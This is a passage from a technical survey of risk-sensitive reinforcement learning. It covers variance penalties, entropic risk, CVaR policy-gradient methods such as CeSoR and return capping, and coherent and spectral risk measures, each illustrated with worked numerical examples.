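| 0 | 339.7 | 55.4 | 58.84 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 318.3 | 14.1 | 56.59 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 322.6 | 9.6 | 57.03 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 329.3 | 21.3 | 58.04 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

The paper selects λ = 0.01, which cuts the standard deviation of the return by 63% and the mean current by 6%. But λ = 0.1 does as well or better on every measure except the worst 10% of returns. A designer concerned mainly with bad episodes would choose λ = 1, which has the best lower tail even though its returns are more spread out than with either smaller value.

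The paper defends variance partly because a single parameter, λ, controls the trade-off between risk and return. Its own method weakens this argument, because the researchers had to tune λ separately for each estimation method. The algorithm penalizes fluctuations in the agent's value estimates during training rather than measuring the variance of returns directly, and the size of those fluctuations depends on the estimation method.

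Penalizing variance is also safer when returns are roughly normal. One normal distribution dominates another only if it has a higher mean and the same variance, and the mean-variance objective then ranks the two correctly. The option that pays 0 or 10 is a problem because its returns can't fall below 0, despite their large variance.

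## What does exponential utility do?

Exponential utility applies the function exp(βG) to each return G before averaging, and the number β sets the attitude to risk. Converting the average back into units of reward gives the entropic risk measure:

ρ(G, β) = (1/β) log E[exp(βG)].

This is the return's certainty equivalent. A negative β makes the agent risk-averse, and a positive β makes it risk-seeking. Some papers, such as *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025), use the opposite sign. The table applies the measure to the earlier option that gives a return of 0 or 10 with equal chance.

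| β | Entropic value | Mean + (β/2) × variance |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.69 | −7.5 |
| −0.2 | 2.83 | 2.5 |
| −0.1 | 3.80 | 3.75 |
| Near 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 6.20 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 9.31 | 17.5 |

The measure approaches the mean as β approaches 0, the worst possible return (here 0) as β goes to minus infinity, and the best (here 10) as β goes to plus infinity. The last column shows the first two terms of a series expansion, E[G] + (β/2)Var(G) + …, whose later terms involve skewness and higher moments. Mild exponential risk aversion is therefore almost the same as a variance penalty with λ = −β/2. For a normal return with mean μ and variance σ², the later terms are zero and the value is exactly μ + βσ²/2.

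The two objectives diverge when β is large in magnitude. At β = −1, a mean-variance agent prefers a certain 0 to the gamble, as before. An entropic agent takes the gamble, which never pays less than 0 and has an entropic value of 0.69. Raising the prize from 10 to 100 leaves that value at about 0.69. The entropic measure is monotone for every β because exp(βG)/β always increases with G.

### Planning backward

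Howard and Matheson showed how to optimize this measure one step at a time. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) sets out their method for a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Set the value V to zero after the last step. Then work backward, computing for each state s

V(s) = maxₐ (1/β) log E[exp(β(r + V(s′)))],

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state.

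This works because the exponential of a sum is a product. If the agent has already collected c and will collect F later, then exp(β(c + F)) = exp(βc) × exp(βF). The factor exp(βc) is a fixed positive number that multiplies the result of every action equally, so it can't change which action is best. The agent needs to know its state and the time left, but not its past rewards, and it gains nothing by randomizing.

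Suppose β = −0.2 and there are two steps. At the first step, the agent chooses between a sure 2 and a coin toss that pays 0 or 10. At the second, it chooses between a sure 3 and another toss with the same payoffs. Each toss is worth 2.83 under the entropic measure, so the agent takes the 3 at the second step. At the first step, the total value is 2.83 + 3 = 5.83 with the toss and 5 with the sure 2, so the agent tosses the coin. Its return is then 3 or 13, and applying the entropic measure directly to that return also gives 5.83.

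The agent makes the same second choice whatever the first toss pays. After a 0, the average of exp(βG) is 0.549 if it takes the 3 and 0.568 if it tosses again. Lower is better when β is negative, so the agent takes the 3. After a 10, both averages shrink by the same factor, to 0.074 and 0.077. A mean-variance agent with the matching penalty, λ = 0.1, would instead toss again after a 0 and take the 3 after a 10, because this brings the low totals closer on average to the high ones. That plan scores 6.15, against 5.5 for always taking the 3.

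*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) describes the general result that a single policy is optimal from every state and time under the entropic risk measure, which is not true of most other risk measures. This follows from a nesting property. Applying the measure to the outcomes of the second step, and then to the results across the first, gives the same value as applying it once to the whole return. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, note that the entropic measure, with the mean as its limiting case, is the only law-invariant convex risk measure with this property.

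An entropic agent therefore never takes more risk because it is behind. McMillen and Veloso's robot soccer team started attacking when behind only because its reward depended on winning. If it had maximized the exponential utility of its final goal difference, it would have used one play for the whole game, whatever the score: defensive for β = −1, balanced for β = −0.2 and offensive for β = 1.

### What discounting breaks

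With a discount factor γ, the return from step t onward enters the total multiplied by γᵗ. Hau and colleagues prove that shrinking a return has the same effect on risk aversion as shrinking β:

ρ(cG, β) = c × ρ(G, cβ).

The agent's effective β at step t is therefore βγᵗ. If γ = 0.9 and β starts at −1, the effective β is about −0.1 after 22 steps. The agent may act cautiously in a state early on and take risks in the same state later, so in general no fixed rule for choosing actions in each state is optimal, even in a task that never ends.

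Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate this with an example that Stratton Jaquette published in 1976. At every second step, the agent chooses between a gamble that pays 0 or 4 with equal chance (mean 2) and a safer one that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise (mean 1.4). The discount factor is 1/2 per step, so the effective β shrinks by a factor of four between choices. At the first choice β is −1, and the agent takes the safer gamble because it is worth 1.10 and the riskier one 0.68. At the second choice β is −0.25, which makes the safer gamble worth 1.26 and the riskier one 1.52. The agent switches to the riskier gamble and takes it at every later choice.

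A nested objective keeps β constant by applying the risk measure afresh at every step:

V(s) = maxₐ {r + γρ(V(s′), β)}.

The nested objective has an optimal policy that depends only on the state. In Jaquette's example, this policy always takes the safer gamble. Without discounting, the nested objective agrees with the exponential utility of the total return. With discounting, it is harder to interpret because its value is no longer the certainty equivalent of the total return.

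*Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) favours nesting. It objects that an agent maximizing the exponential utility of the discounted total is not time-consistent, and that its decisions "can be completely irrational". In Jaquette's example, an agent that solved the problem again at the second choice, with β reset to −1, would abandon its plan and play safe. The criticism is too harsh if later rewards really are worth less, since smaller stakes call for less caution. But designers often discount only to keep the total finite or to make training easier, in which case the fading risk aversion is an unintended side effect.

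### The adversary interpretation

A risk-averse entropic agent acts like a risk-neutral agent whose adversary can change the odds at a price. For negative β,

ρ(G, β) = min over Q of {E_Q[G] + (1/|β|) × KL(Q‖P)}.

Here P is the true distribution of outcomes, Q is the adversary's replacement, and E_Q is the average under Q. KL(Q‖P) is their relative entropy, the average of log(Q/P) under Q. It is zero when P and Q are equal and grows as they diverge. The more risk-averse the agent is, the smaller the adversary's penalty for a given change.

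The adversary's best choice is to multiply each outcome's probability by exp(βG) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the toss between 0 and 10 with β = −0.2, this raises the chance of a 0 from 50% to 88%. The mean falls to 1.19 and the penalty for changing the probabilities adds 1.64, for a total of 2.83, as in the table. In an MDP, the adversary shifts each transition's probabilities toward states with poor prospects. When β is positive, a helper shifts them in the agent's favour instead.

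Exponential utility gives the agent some protection when its model of the environment is wrong. If the real distribution is within a relative entropy d of the model's, the average return will be at least ρ(G, β) − d/|β|. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (Moharrami et al., 2022) argues that rival approaches such as mean-variance and CVaR don't fully capture this kind of robustness. But the guarantee covers only outcomes that the model considers possible, so an agent whose model rules out a failure gets no protection against it.

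The tilt can also be extreme. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can earn 0 safely at each step or take a risky action that earns 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a trap, where the reward is −10 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, the trap is worth −100. A risk-neutral agent values the risky action at 0.917 and takes it. Under the nested objective with β = −0.1, the value is −47.59, because the adversary raises the chance of the trap from 1% to 99.6%. A β that barely affects ordinary gambles can thus amount to worst-case planning when a very bad return is possible.

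### Dependence on units

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer divides every reward in the trap example by 10 and leaves β unchanged, the value of the risky action becomes −0.053, or −0.53 in the original units, instead of −47.59. To preserve the agent's preferences, the designer must also multiply β by 10. This dependence on scale makes β hard to set without experimenting, and the variance penalty has the same drawback.

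Entropic value at risk (EVaR) removes the dependence on units. The designer picks a fraction α between 0 and 1, and EVaR is the highest value of ρ(G, β) + log(α)/|β| over all negative β. EVaR doubles when every reward doubles, and it never exceeds the average of the worst fraction α of returns. Hau and colleagues optimize it by solving the entropic problem for many values of β and keeping the best result. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) also prefers it to the entropic measure, partly because α is easier to interpret.

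### Why learning is difficult

Planning assumes known transition probabilities. A learning agent has only samples, and the logarithm in the Bellman equation makes them awkward to use. For a single sampled return G, (1/β) log exp(βG) equals G, so averaging this quantity over samples estimates the ordinary mean. An agent that learned from one sample at a time in this way would be risk-neutral for any β.

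One remedy is to learn the exponentiated value Z = exp(βV), which follows the exponential Bellman equation:

Z(s) = E[exp(βr) × Z(s′)].

The expectation is now on the outside, so each sampled transition gives an unbiased estimate. But with β = 1 and a return of 100, Z is about 10⁴³, too large for the 32-bit format that neural networks commonly use. With β = −1 and the same return, Z is so close to zero that the network has almost nothing to learn from.

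Policy gradients have a similar problem because they weight each episode by exp(βG). At β = −1, an episode that returns 0 counts about 22,000 times as much as one that returns 10, so a single bad episode can dominate a batch. Moharrami and colleagues show that in tasks that never end, the noise in a natural estimator can have infinite variance even when the current estimate is exactly right. They cap the exponential and raise the cap during training, so the estimate still converges to the correct value.

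### A deep-learning version

*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* trains an actor network, which chooses actions, and critic networks, which estimate their value. The critics output the logarithm of Z to avoid representing the huge number itself. The training error still compares exponentials, and its gradient contains a factor that can become extremely large. The method divides the factors in each batch by a common amount and then clips their exponents. In the robot tests below, clipping limits the largest factor in a batch to about 150 times the smallest. Clipping also makes the update deviate from the exact gradient.

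The researchers first tried both kinds of critic on CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, with β set to −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. The critic that learned Z directly found an optimal policy for only one of these values, while the stabilized critic found one for all four.

They also trained an agent without neural networks to cross a 10 × 10 grid beside a cliff. The agent received a penalty of 1 for each move and 10 for a fall, and with probability 0.2 it moved to a random neighbouring square. After 50,000 episodes with β = −1, it took a longer path away from the cliff. With β = 1 it walked along the edge, and with β = 0.1 it behaved like a risk-neutral agent. With β = −10 the value estimates exploded and the agent could not reach its goal.

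The main tests used three simulated robots, Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, that could earn reward by moving in either direction. On one side, the researchers added noise to every reward, with mean zero and standard deviation 10 (7 for Ant). They ran each algorithm ten times for a million steps, choosing β for their own method from −0.05, −0.01 and −0.0025. Small values are enough because the effect of the noise adds up over the steps. At β = −0.01, each step with a standard deviation of 10 lowers the entropic value by 0.5.

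With the new method, the robots learned to spend little time in the noisy region. The method outperformed an earlier exponential actor-critic on all three robots. Its final returns were similar to those of a method that penalizes reward volatility, and higher on Ant, the most complex robot. But the robots could get the same average return by going the other way, so the tests show that the method detects risk without measuring how well it trades return for safety. The method also discounts future values by 0.99 while keeping β fixed, so it optimizes something closer to the nested objective than to the exponential utility of the discounted total.

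### Q-learning with guarantees

Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state and updates the estimate after every transition. Thoppe and colleagues developed two versions for discounted exponential utility. Both store a separate number for every state and action. One keeps a fast-moving average of the exponentiated values and slowly moves its value estimates toward the logarithm of that average. The other updates the exponentiated values directly.

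Both versions provably converge with probability 1. For the version with two speeds, the error after n updates shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n if a simulator supplies independent samples of states and actions. For the direct version, a comparable rate has been proved only in a simplified case with a single unknown.

Both algorithms converge to the solution of the nested problem. The paper also presents a theorem equating this solution with the exponential utility of the whole discounted return, but Jaquette's example contradicts it. If the agent always takes the safer gamble, the nested value with β = −1 is 1.40, while the certainty equivalent of the discounted return is 1.46 under the paper's conversion between the two values of β. The convergence proofs don't depend on that theorem, so they still hold. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic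 Risk* (2026) explicitly studies the nested objective for agents that learn from a fixed dataset.

Other work avoids discounting by optimizing the long-run average per step, and a fixed policy can then be optimal with a constant β. In *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026) rescale the exponentiated values after every update, which is harmless because only the ratios between values affect the choice of action. They prove that the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

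Sassone and Pang (2026), in *Two-timescale variational Q-learning for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains*, present an algorithm that learns both value estimates and the tilted transition probabilities that the adversary would choose. The value update uses only an ordinary average under those probabilities plus the relative-entropy term, so the algorithm never exponentiates the running cost. They prove that it converges with probability 1. In a simulation where the agent controls how hard a server works to clear a queue, the algorithm's errors were smaller and less variable than those of an earlier exponential Q-learning algorithm by Vivek Borkar, especially in short runs.

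## What does conditional value at risk do, and how is it trained?

The parameters λ and β from the last two sections are hard to set because their effect depends on the scale of the rewards. With conditional value at risk (CVaR), the designer instead chooses a fraction α, and a policy's score is its average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

Suppose a policy has ten equally likely returns: −20, −5, 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 10. Their mean is 2. For α = 0.2, the tail consists of −20 and −5, so the CVaR is their mean, −12.5. The value at risk (VaR) is the return at the edge of the tail, here −5. It is the lowest return for which the probability of doing no better is at least α. If only part of an outcome's probability fits in the tail, CVaR counts only that part. For α = 0.25, the tail is −20, −5 and half of the 0, so the CVaR is −25/2.5 = −10. At α = 1 the CVaR equals the mean,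 and for α of 0.1 or less it equals the worst return, −20.

VaR does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. If the −20 became −200, the VaR would still be −5, but the CVaR would fall to −102.5. Neither measure depends on how good the outcomes above the tail are, so changing one of the 10s to 1,000 would affect neither. Improving an outcome can never lower the CVaR, so CVaR avoids the main flaw of the variance penalty. CVaR is also coherent, meaning it satisfies a set of axioms from finance that VaR does not.

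### Finding the tail with a threshold

Computing CVaR seems to require finding the quantile first and then averaging below it. Rockafellar and Uryasev combined the two steps into one maximization:

CVaR(G) = max over η of {η − E[(η − G)⁺]/α}.

Here (η − G)⁺ is the shortfall, or how far the return G falls below η, and is zero if G doesn't fall below η. The table shows the formula applied to the ten returns with α = 0.2.

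| η | Mean shortfall | η − mean shortfall/0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0 | −20 |
| −10 | 1 | −15 |
| −5 | 1.5 | −12.5 |
| 0 | 2.5 | −12.5 |
| 2 | 3.1 | −13.5 |
| 10 | 8 | −30 |

Raising η by one point adds 1 to the first term, but it also adds a point to the shortfall of every outcome below η, which subtracts P(G < η)/α. The net change is positive as long as less than a fraction α of outcomes lie below η, so the maximum is at the VaR. (Here any η from −5 to 0 gives the maximum, because no outcome lies between those values.) If exactly a fraction α of outcomes lie at or below η, the mean shortfall is α(η − CVaR). Dividing this by α and subtracting the result from η gives the CVaR.

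An agent can learn η from experience without sorting returns. After each episode, it raises η by a small step if the return was above η and lowers it by 1/α − 1 times that step if the return was below. With α = 0.05, one episode below η cancels nineteen above it, so η settles at the value that 5% of returns fall below.

### Steep below the threshold, flat above it

For a fixed η, the agent maximizes ordinary expected utility, with the utility function η − (η − G)⁺/α. Each point of return below η lowers utility by 1/α, which is 20 when α = 0.05, and points above η add nothing. Unlike a pass mark, which gives every return below the threshold the same score, this utility keeps falling as the return gets worse.

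But η changes with the policy, and this can leave an agent stuck with a worse policy. Suppose the agent can switch from the ten returns above to a sure −8, which has a better CVaR at α = 0.2 (−8 against −12.5). While η is still at −5, the sure −8 has a utility of −5 − 3/0.2 = −20, so switching appears to make things worse. A policy that switches in only a tenth of its episodes is in fact worse, with a CVaR of −13.25. The agent has to change its behaviour a lot to improve the CVaR, but gradient methods change it in small steps.

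### The policy gradient

*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, by Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), derives the standard training method. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for N episodes and sort the returns.
2. Estimate the VaR by q, the return at position αN from the bottom (rounded up).
3. Give each episode with a return R at or below q the weight (R − q)/(αN), and every other episode a weight of zero.
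4. Multiply each weight by the sum of ∇ log π over the episode's actions, and move the policy parameters in the direction of the total.

If the ten returns were a batch, q would be −5. The episode that returned −20 would get a weight of −7.5, and the other nine would get zero. No weight is ever positive, so the update makes the actions in bad episodes less likely and never directly reinforces a good episode.

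The ordinary policy gradient allows any baseline, but the CVaR gradient must subtract the quantile q. A change in the policy also changes which episodes belong to the tail, and Tamar and colleagues show that subtracting q accounts for this exactly. It also keeps the weights the same if 100 is added to every return. Without the subtraction, the two worst episodes would then have positive scores of 80 and 95, and the update would make them more probable. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, a 2026 paper, explains the result using the threshold formula. Because η is already at its best value, a small change in η has no first-order effect, so the gradient can be computed with η held fixed.

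Estimating q from the same batch biases the gradient, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. Tamar and colleagues prove that the method converges to a local optimum if returns are continuous and the batches grow fast enough.

### Wasted episodes and blindness to success

The first practical problem is that training uses only a small fraction of the episodes it collects. With α = 0.05, a batch of 100 episodes has only five in the tail, and the best of those five has a weight of zero because its return equals q. The learner would need a batch of about 2,000 to get roughly 100 useful episodes, which a risk-neutral learner gets from a batch of 100.

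A second problem is that the discarded episodes are the good ones. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this "blindness to success" and demonstrates it in a maze where reaching the target earns 16 points and each step loses 1, up to a total of 32. A short path crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes. The guard takes a random number of points, averaging 32, so the expected loss from crossing is 6.4 points. The short path is still best on average, but a longer path around the guard has the best CVaR at α = 0.05.

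The agent trained with the CVaR gradient never learned to take the long path. At one point it was taking that path in about half of its training episodes, but none of those episodes was in the worst 5%. The agent did learn to avoid the guard. After about ten updates, it reached neither the guard nor the target in the worst episodes of most batches, and those episodes all returned −32. Each of those returns equalled q, so every weight was zero and learning stopped.

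Greenberg and colleagues prove that a flat tail of this kind is almost impossible to escape. If the worst fraction β of returns are identical and β is larger than α, the chance of escaping within n updates is at most n × exp(−2N(β − α)²), where N is the number of episodes in each batch. For α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and batches of 400, the chance is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches lower this bound because they estimate the quantile more accurately. The maze agent's flat tail was even wider, with about 90% of its episodes returning −32.

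### Starting soft and sampling hard conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The first, soft risk, starts training at α = 1 and lowers α steadily to its target over the first 80% of training, so the agent learns from good episodes early. The second is a sampler that picks difficult conditions more often. In the maze, it learns to raise the guard's frequency and fee. To correct for this oversampling, the update gives less weight to episodes from conditions the sampler has made more common, so if guards appear twice as often, each episode with a guard counts half as much.

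| Method | Mean return | Mean of worst 5% | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 | Takes the short path |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 | Never reaches the target |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 | Takes the long path |

Neither soft risk nor the sampler was enough on its own. With soft risk alone, the agent tried the long path but learned the short one while α was high. By the time α was low enough to favour the long path, the agent had stopped trying it. With the sampler alone, the agent remained blind to success.

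CeSoR also did well in two other simulations, both with α = 0.01. In one, a car had to follow an erratic driver closely without colliding. CeSoR kept a safer distance and cut the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28%, while the plain CVaR gradient did worse on that measure than risk-neutral training. In the other, the agent rented servers to handle user requests, which surged about once in 72 episodes. The plain CVaR agent always kept eight servers running, while CeSoR usually kept five and added more during a surge. CeSoR's average cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 17% lower than the plain CVaR agent's and 44% lower than the risk-neutral agent's, and its average cost over all episodes was only 7% higher than the risk-neutral agent's.

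The sampler needs some control over the training conditions. A simulator usually provides this, but an agent that learns from real patients or customers can't choose to see more of the difficult ones.

### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, avoid this requirement. They observe that many tasks call for caution only in some states. A driver on an empty road, for example, can behave like a risk-neutral one. Their policy is a mixture:

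π(a|s) = w(s)π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s))πⁿ(a|s).

The risk-neutral component πⁿ learns from every stored episode. The CVaR gradient trains only π′ and the weight w(s), which sets how often the agent uses π′ in state s. πⁿ reaches the goal early in training, which makes the tail of the return distribution less flat.

In a version of the maze, the plain CVaR gradient was zero most of the time, while the mixture learned the long path. In a lunar-lander task with noisy rewards on the right, the mixture earned about as much as a risk-neutral agent and landed on the left more often. The mixture also steered the HalfCheetah and Ant robots away from a noisy region, while the plain method barely moved them from the starting point. The plain method was good enough for the simpler task of balancing a pendulum.

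The mixture did poorly on the lunar lander when Luo and colleagues trained the risk-neutral network first and then froze it. They suggest that such a network is trained mostly on states along the route it usually takes and chooses poor actions elsewhere. The mixture can also fail when avoiding risk conflicts with maximizing average reward. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) added 70 points to the average reward for landing on the noisy right side, and the mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy.

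### Optimistic exploration

An agent can't learn a safe strategy it has never tried. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) therefore makes the agent optimistic about unfamiliar actions. For each action in each state, the agent estimates the whole distribution of returns. It then moves probability c/√n from the lowest returns to the highest possible return, where n is the number of times it has tried the action and c is a constant. It chooses the action with the best CVaR after this change.

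Suppose the ten returns are the agent's estimate for an action, 10 is the highest possible return and c/√n is 0.1. The −20 then becomes 10, and the CVaR at α = 0.2 rises from −12.5 to −2.5. Once the agent has tried the action four times as many times, the shift halves. A truly dangerous action therefore becomes less attractive to the agent with experience.

Keramati and colleagues compared this method with occasional random exploration at α = 0.25. This method learned faster in a machine-replacement problem and an HIV treatment simulator. In a diabetes simulator, they tuned both methods on one virtual patient and tested them on three others. The share of training episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar fell from 11.2% to 4.2% for one patient, from 2.3% to 1.4% for another and from 3.3% to 1.7% for the third.

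These reductions came from faster learning, since the method does nothing to avoid harm while it explores. Keramati and colleagues recommend it where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic. The method also doesn't account for the reward collected so far, so the policy it learns may not have the best CVaR for the whole return.

### Capping returns

Return capping uses every episode but replaces any return above a cap C with C. This follows from the threshold formula, because for a fixed η, minimizing the mean shortfall is the same as maximizing E[min(G, η)]. Mead and colleagues prove that if C is the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, any policy that maximizes the average capped return also has the best CVaR. A successful episode now scores higher than an idle one, so training reinforces it.

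The agent receives the capped return step by step. If the cap is 10 and a reward of 3 takes the running total from 9 to 12, the agent gets only 1. Since the right cap is unknown at the start, the algorithm moves the cap C toward the VaR of each new batch. It also sets a minimum for C, usually just above the return of a policy that does nothing. Without this minimum, the cap could sink to the level of a flat tail and the gradient would vanish again.

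Mead and colleagues tested return capping on a harder version of Greenberg's maze, in which an idle agent keeps losing points for up to 161 steps. They also built a stronger baseline by applying proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, to the worst episodes only. All six return-capping runs learned the long path. Of the six PPO runs, two learned the long path, one learned the short path, and three never reached the target reliably. None of the plain CVaR-gradient runs reached the target.

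In another test, the agent started with 16 tokens and played six rounds, each with an 80% chance of winning. In each round it could bet any share of its tokens, in steps of one-eighth. Betting everything each time gives the highest mean but loses everything 74% of the time. With α = 0.2, the agent trained with the plain CVaR gradient learned to bet nothing, even though cautious bets would have improved its worst outcomes. Return capping did better than both baselines. The gap was smaller in a route-planning task, where PPO performed about as well in six of eight runs but failed in the other two.

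Results can depend heavily on the minimum cap. Setting it to the theoretically correct value worked best in the betting game but led maze agents to take the short path. A low minimum worked better in the maze because any route that beat the cap initially scored the same, so training did not favor the shorter one. The usual low minimum did not work reliably on the lunar lander, so Mead and colleagues had to set the cap to the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, which took another 400,000 steps to train.

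### Reward redistribution and quantile gradients

An older method, which Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published in 2011, finds the best policy for each value of η by adding the running total to the state. But it gives no reward until the episode ends and then penalizes the agent for the whole shortfall, so the agent gets little guidance before then. In a discounted task that never ends, the method's per-step rewards are all zero, so a learner can satisfy its equation by setting every value to zero, without learning anything.

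In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) penalize the agent at each step by the change in its shortfall, which is how far its total reward is below a threshold. For example, if the threshold is −10 and a reward of −5 takes the total from −8 to −13, the penalty is 3. Without discounting, this gives the same reward as return capping. The resulting Bellman equation has a single bounded solution, and standard algorithms converge to it.

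Their version of Q-learning also learns for every threshold on a grid at once, because a single observed reward is enough to calculate how the shortfall would have changed for each one. After training, the designer can choose any α and look up the best starting threshold. Muni and colleagues tested this with 5,000 thresholds on a simulated robot that had to cross a map with craters. As α fell, the robot took a longer route and entered fewer craters. The results closely matched those of a planner that was given the map, except for α between about 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes.

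The method has so far been tested only on small problems where a table can hold every value. Small values of α also require a finer grid. If the thresholds are Δ apart, the error in the CVaR is at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α). For γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.09 at α = 1 and 1.8 at α = 0.05.

CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels from 0 to α. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses this fact to add a gradient for these quantiles to the usual CVaR gradient. The objective is still CVaR. The quantiles obey a step-by-step equation, so the agent can learn them from all its data, including successful episodes. In tasks where risk-averse behaviour is easy to recognize, the agent learned much more efficiently with the combined gradient than with the CVaR gradient alone, and consistently outperformed agents trained with other existing methods.

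## How should one choose among coherent, spectral and distortion risk measures?

CVaR is one of many risk measures that avoid the main flaw of the variance penalty, and which option is best can depend on which of these measures is used. Suppose option A pays 5 for sure, B pays 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, and C pays 10 with probability 0.98 and otherwise −20. None of the three dominates another.

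| Objective | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 9 | 9.4 | C, B, A |
| VaR at 5% | 5 | 0 | 10 | C, A, B |
| CVaR at 10% | 5 | 0 | 4 | A, C, B |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 5 | 4.5 | 0.58 | A, B, C |
| Entropic, β = −0.1 | 5 | 8.41 | 6.77 | B, C, A |
| Entropic, β = −0.2 | 5 | 7.53 | −1.01 | B, A, C |

All six possible rankings of the three options appear here. VaR ranks C first because a 2% chance of disaster is too small to affect the 5% quantile. CVaR ranks B last because the worst tenth of B's outcomes are all 0, while four-fifths of C's worst tenth are 10s. In the entropic rows, changing β from −0.1 to −0.2 moves C from second place to last.

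### The four axioms of coherence

Artzner and colleagues called a measure ρ coherent if it satisfies four axioms. For returns, they are:

- Monotonicity: if X is at least as high as Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- Translation: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for any sure payment c.
- Positive scaling: ρ(cX) = cρ(X) for any c ≥ 0.
- Diversification: ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

The mean satisfies all four. So does CVaR, a result that *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) credits to Carlo Acerbi and Dirk Tasche.

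An agent whose objective violates monotonicity may turn down free reward, as the variance-penalized agent did when it refused an option that gave a reward of 0 or 10. If a manufacturer objects to the axiom because it values consistency, the reward is missing a real cost, and adding that cost removes the reason to violate the axiom.

Translation means that a sure bonus doesn't change the agent's preferences. Every objective in the table satisfies it. The argument against it is that a richer agent can tolerate more risk. Under the square-root utility from the first section, a 5% chance of 1000 is worth 2.5 to an agent with nothing, but about 42 to one that already has 1000. Some researchers in finance have therefore relaxed this axiom too, as Jia and colleagues note.

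The variance penalty and the entropic measure violate positive scaling, so their effect depends on the units of reward. At β = −0.1, doubling C's payoffs changes its entropic value from 6.77 to −2.03. Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied argued in 2002 that violating positive scaling can be right, because risk may grow faster than the size of a position. A firm that can absorb a loss of 20 might not survive a loss of 2,000.

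Scaling also leads to all-or-nothing bets. Suppose an agent can stake any amount k on a single even-money bet that it wins with probability 0.8. Under CVaR at 50%, the bet is worth 0.2k, so the agent stakes everything it has, while under CVaR at 20% the bet is worth −k, so the agent stakes nothing. An entropic agent with β = −0.1 stakes about 6.9, even if it has much more.

VaR fails the diversification axiom. With three independent copies of C, the chance that at least one pays −20 is 5.9%. The VaR of the total at 5% is therefore 0, although each copy has a VaR of 10. CVaR at 5% improves from −2 for each copy to −0.72 for the total. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) explains that under a measure that fails this axiom, a company could reduce its reported risk by splitting up. Similarly, an operator who checked the VaR of each robot separately could underestimate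 the risk of the whole fleet.

Many agents have only one return and nothing to combine it with, so they may not need the full diversification axiom. Föllmer and Schied replaced scaling and diversification with the weaker condition of convexity, which requires a combination of half of each of two returns to be worth at least the average of their values. According to *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022), any two of convexity, diversification and scaling imply the third for measures that give a return of zero a value of zero. The entropic measure is convex but lacks scaling, so it must also fail diversification. For example, it values two copies of C that always win or lose together at −2.03, while diversification requires at least 2 × 6.77.

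### Weighting the quantiles

A spectral risk measure, which Acerbi introduced in 2002, is a weighted average of the return's quantiles:

ρ(G) = ∫₀¹ φ(u) q(u) du.

Here q(u) is the quantile at level u, so q(0.05) is the VaR at 5%, and φ(u) is its weight. The function φ, called the spectrum, must be non-negative, which makes the measure monotone, and must average 1, which gives the translation property. The weights must also never increase from worse outcomes to better ones, which gives diversification. Scaling holds automatically. VaR at 5% breaks the diversification rule because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on the worse ones.

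The spectrum of CVaR at level α is 1/α up to α and zero above it. Mixing CVaRs at different levels produces a spectrum that descends in steps, and a continuous mixture can produce any spectral measure. For example, half the mean plus half the CVaR at 10% gives a weight of 5.5 to the worst tenth of outcomes and 0.5 to the rest. Under this measure, B has a value of 4.5 and C has a value of 6.7. The mean minus λ times a Gini penalty is also a spectral measure if λ is at most 1.

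*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* lists several smooth spectra, including the "dual power" spectrum φ(u) = k(1 − u)ᵏ⁻¹. When k is a whole number, the resulting risk measure is the average of the worst of k independent returns. With k = 4, the measure is 6.56 for B and 7.67 for C.

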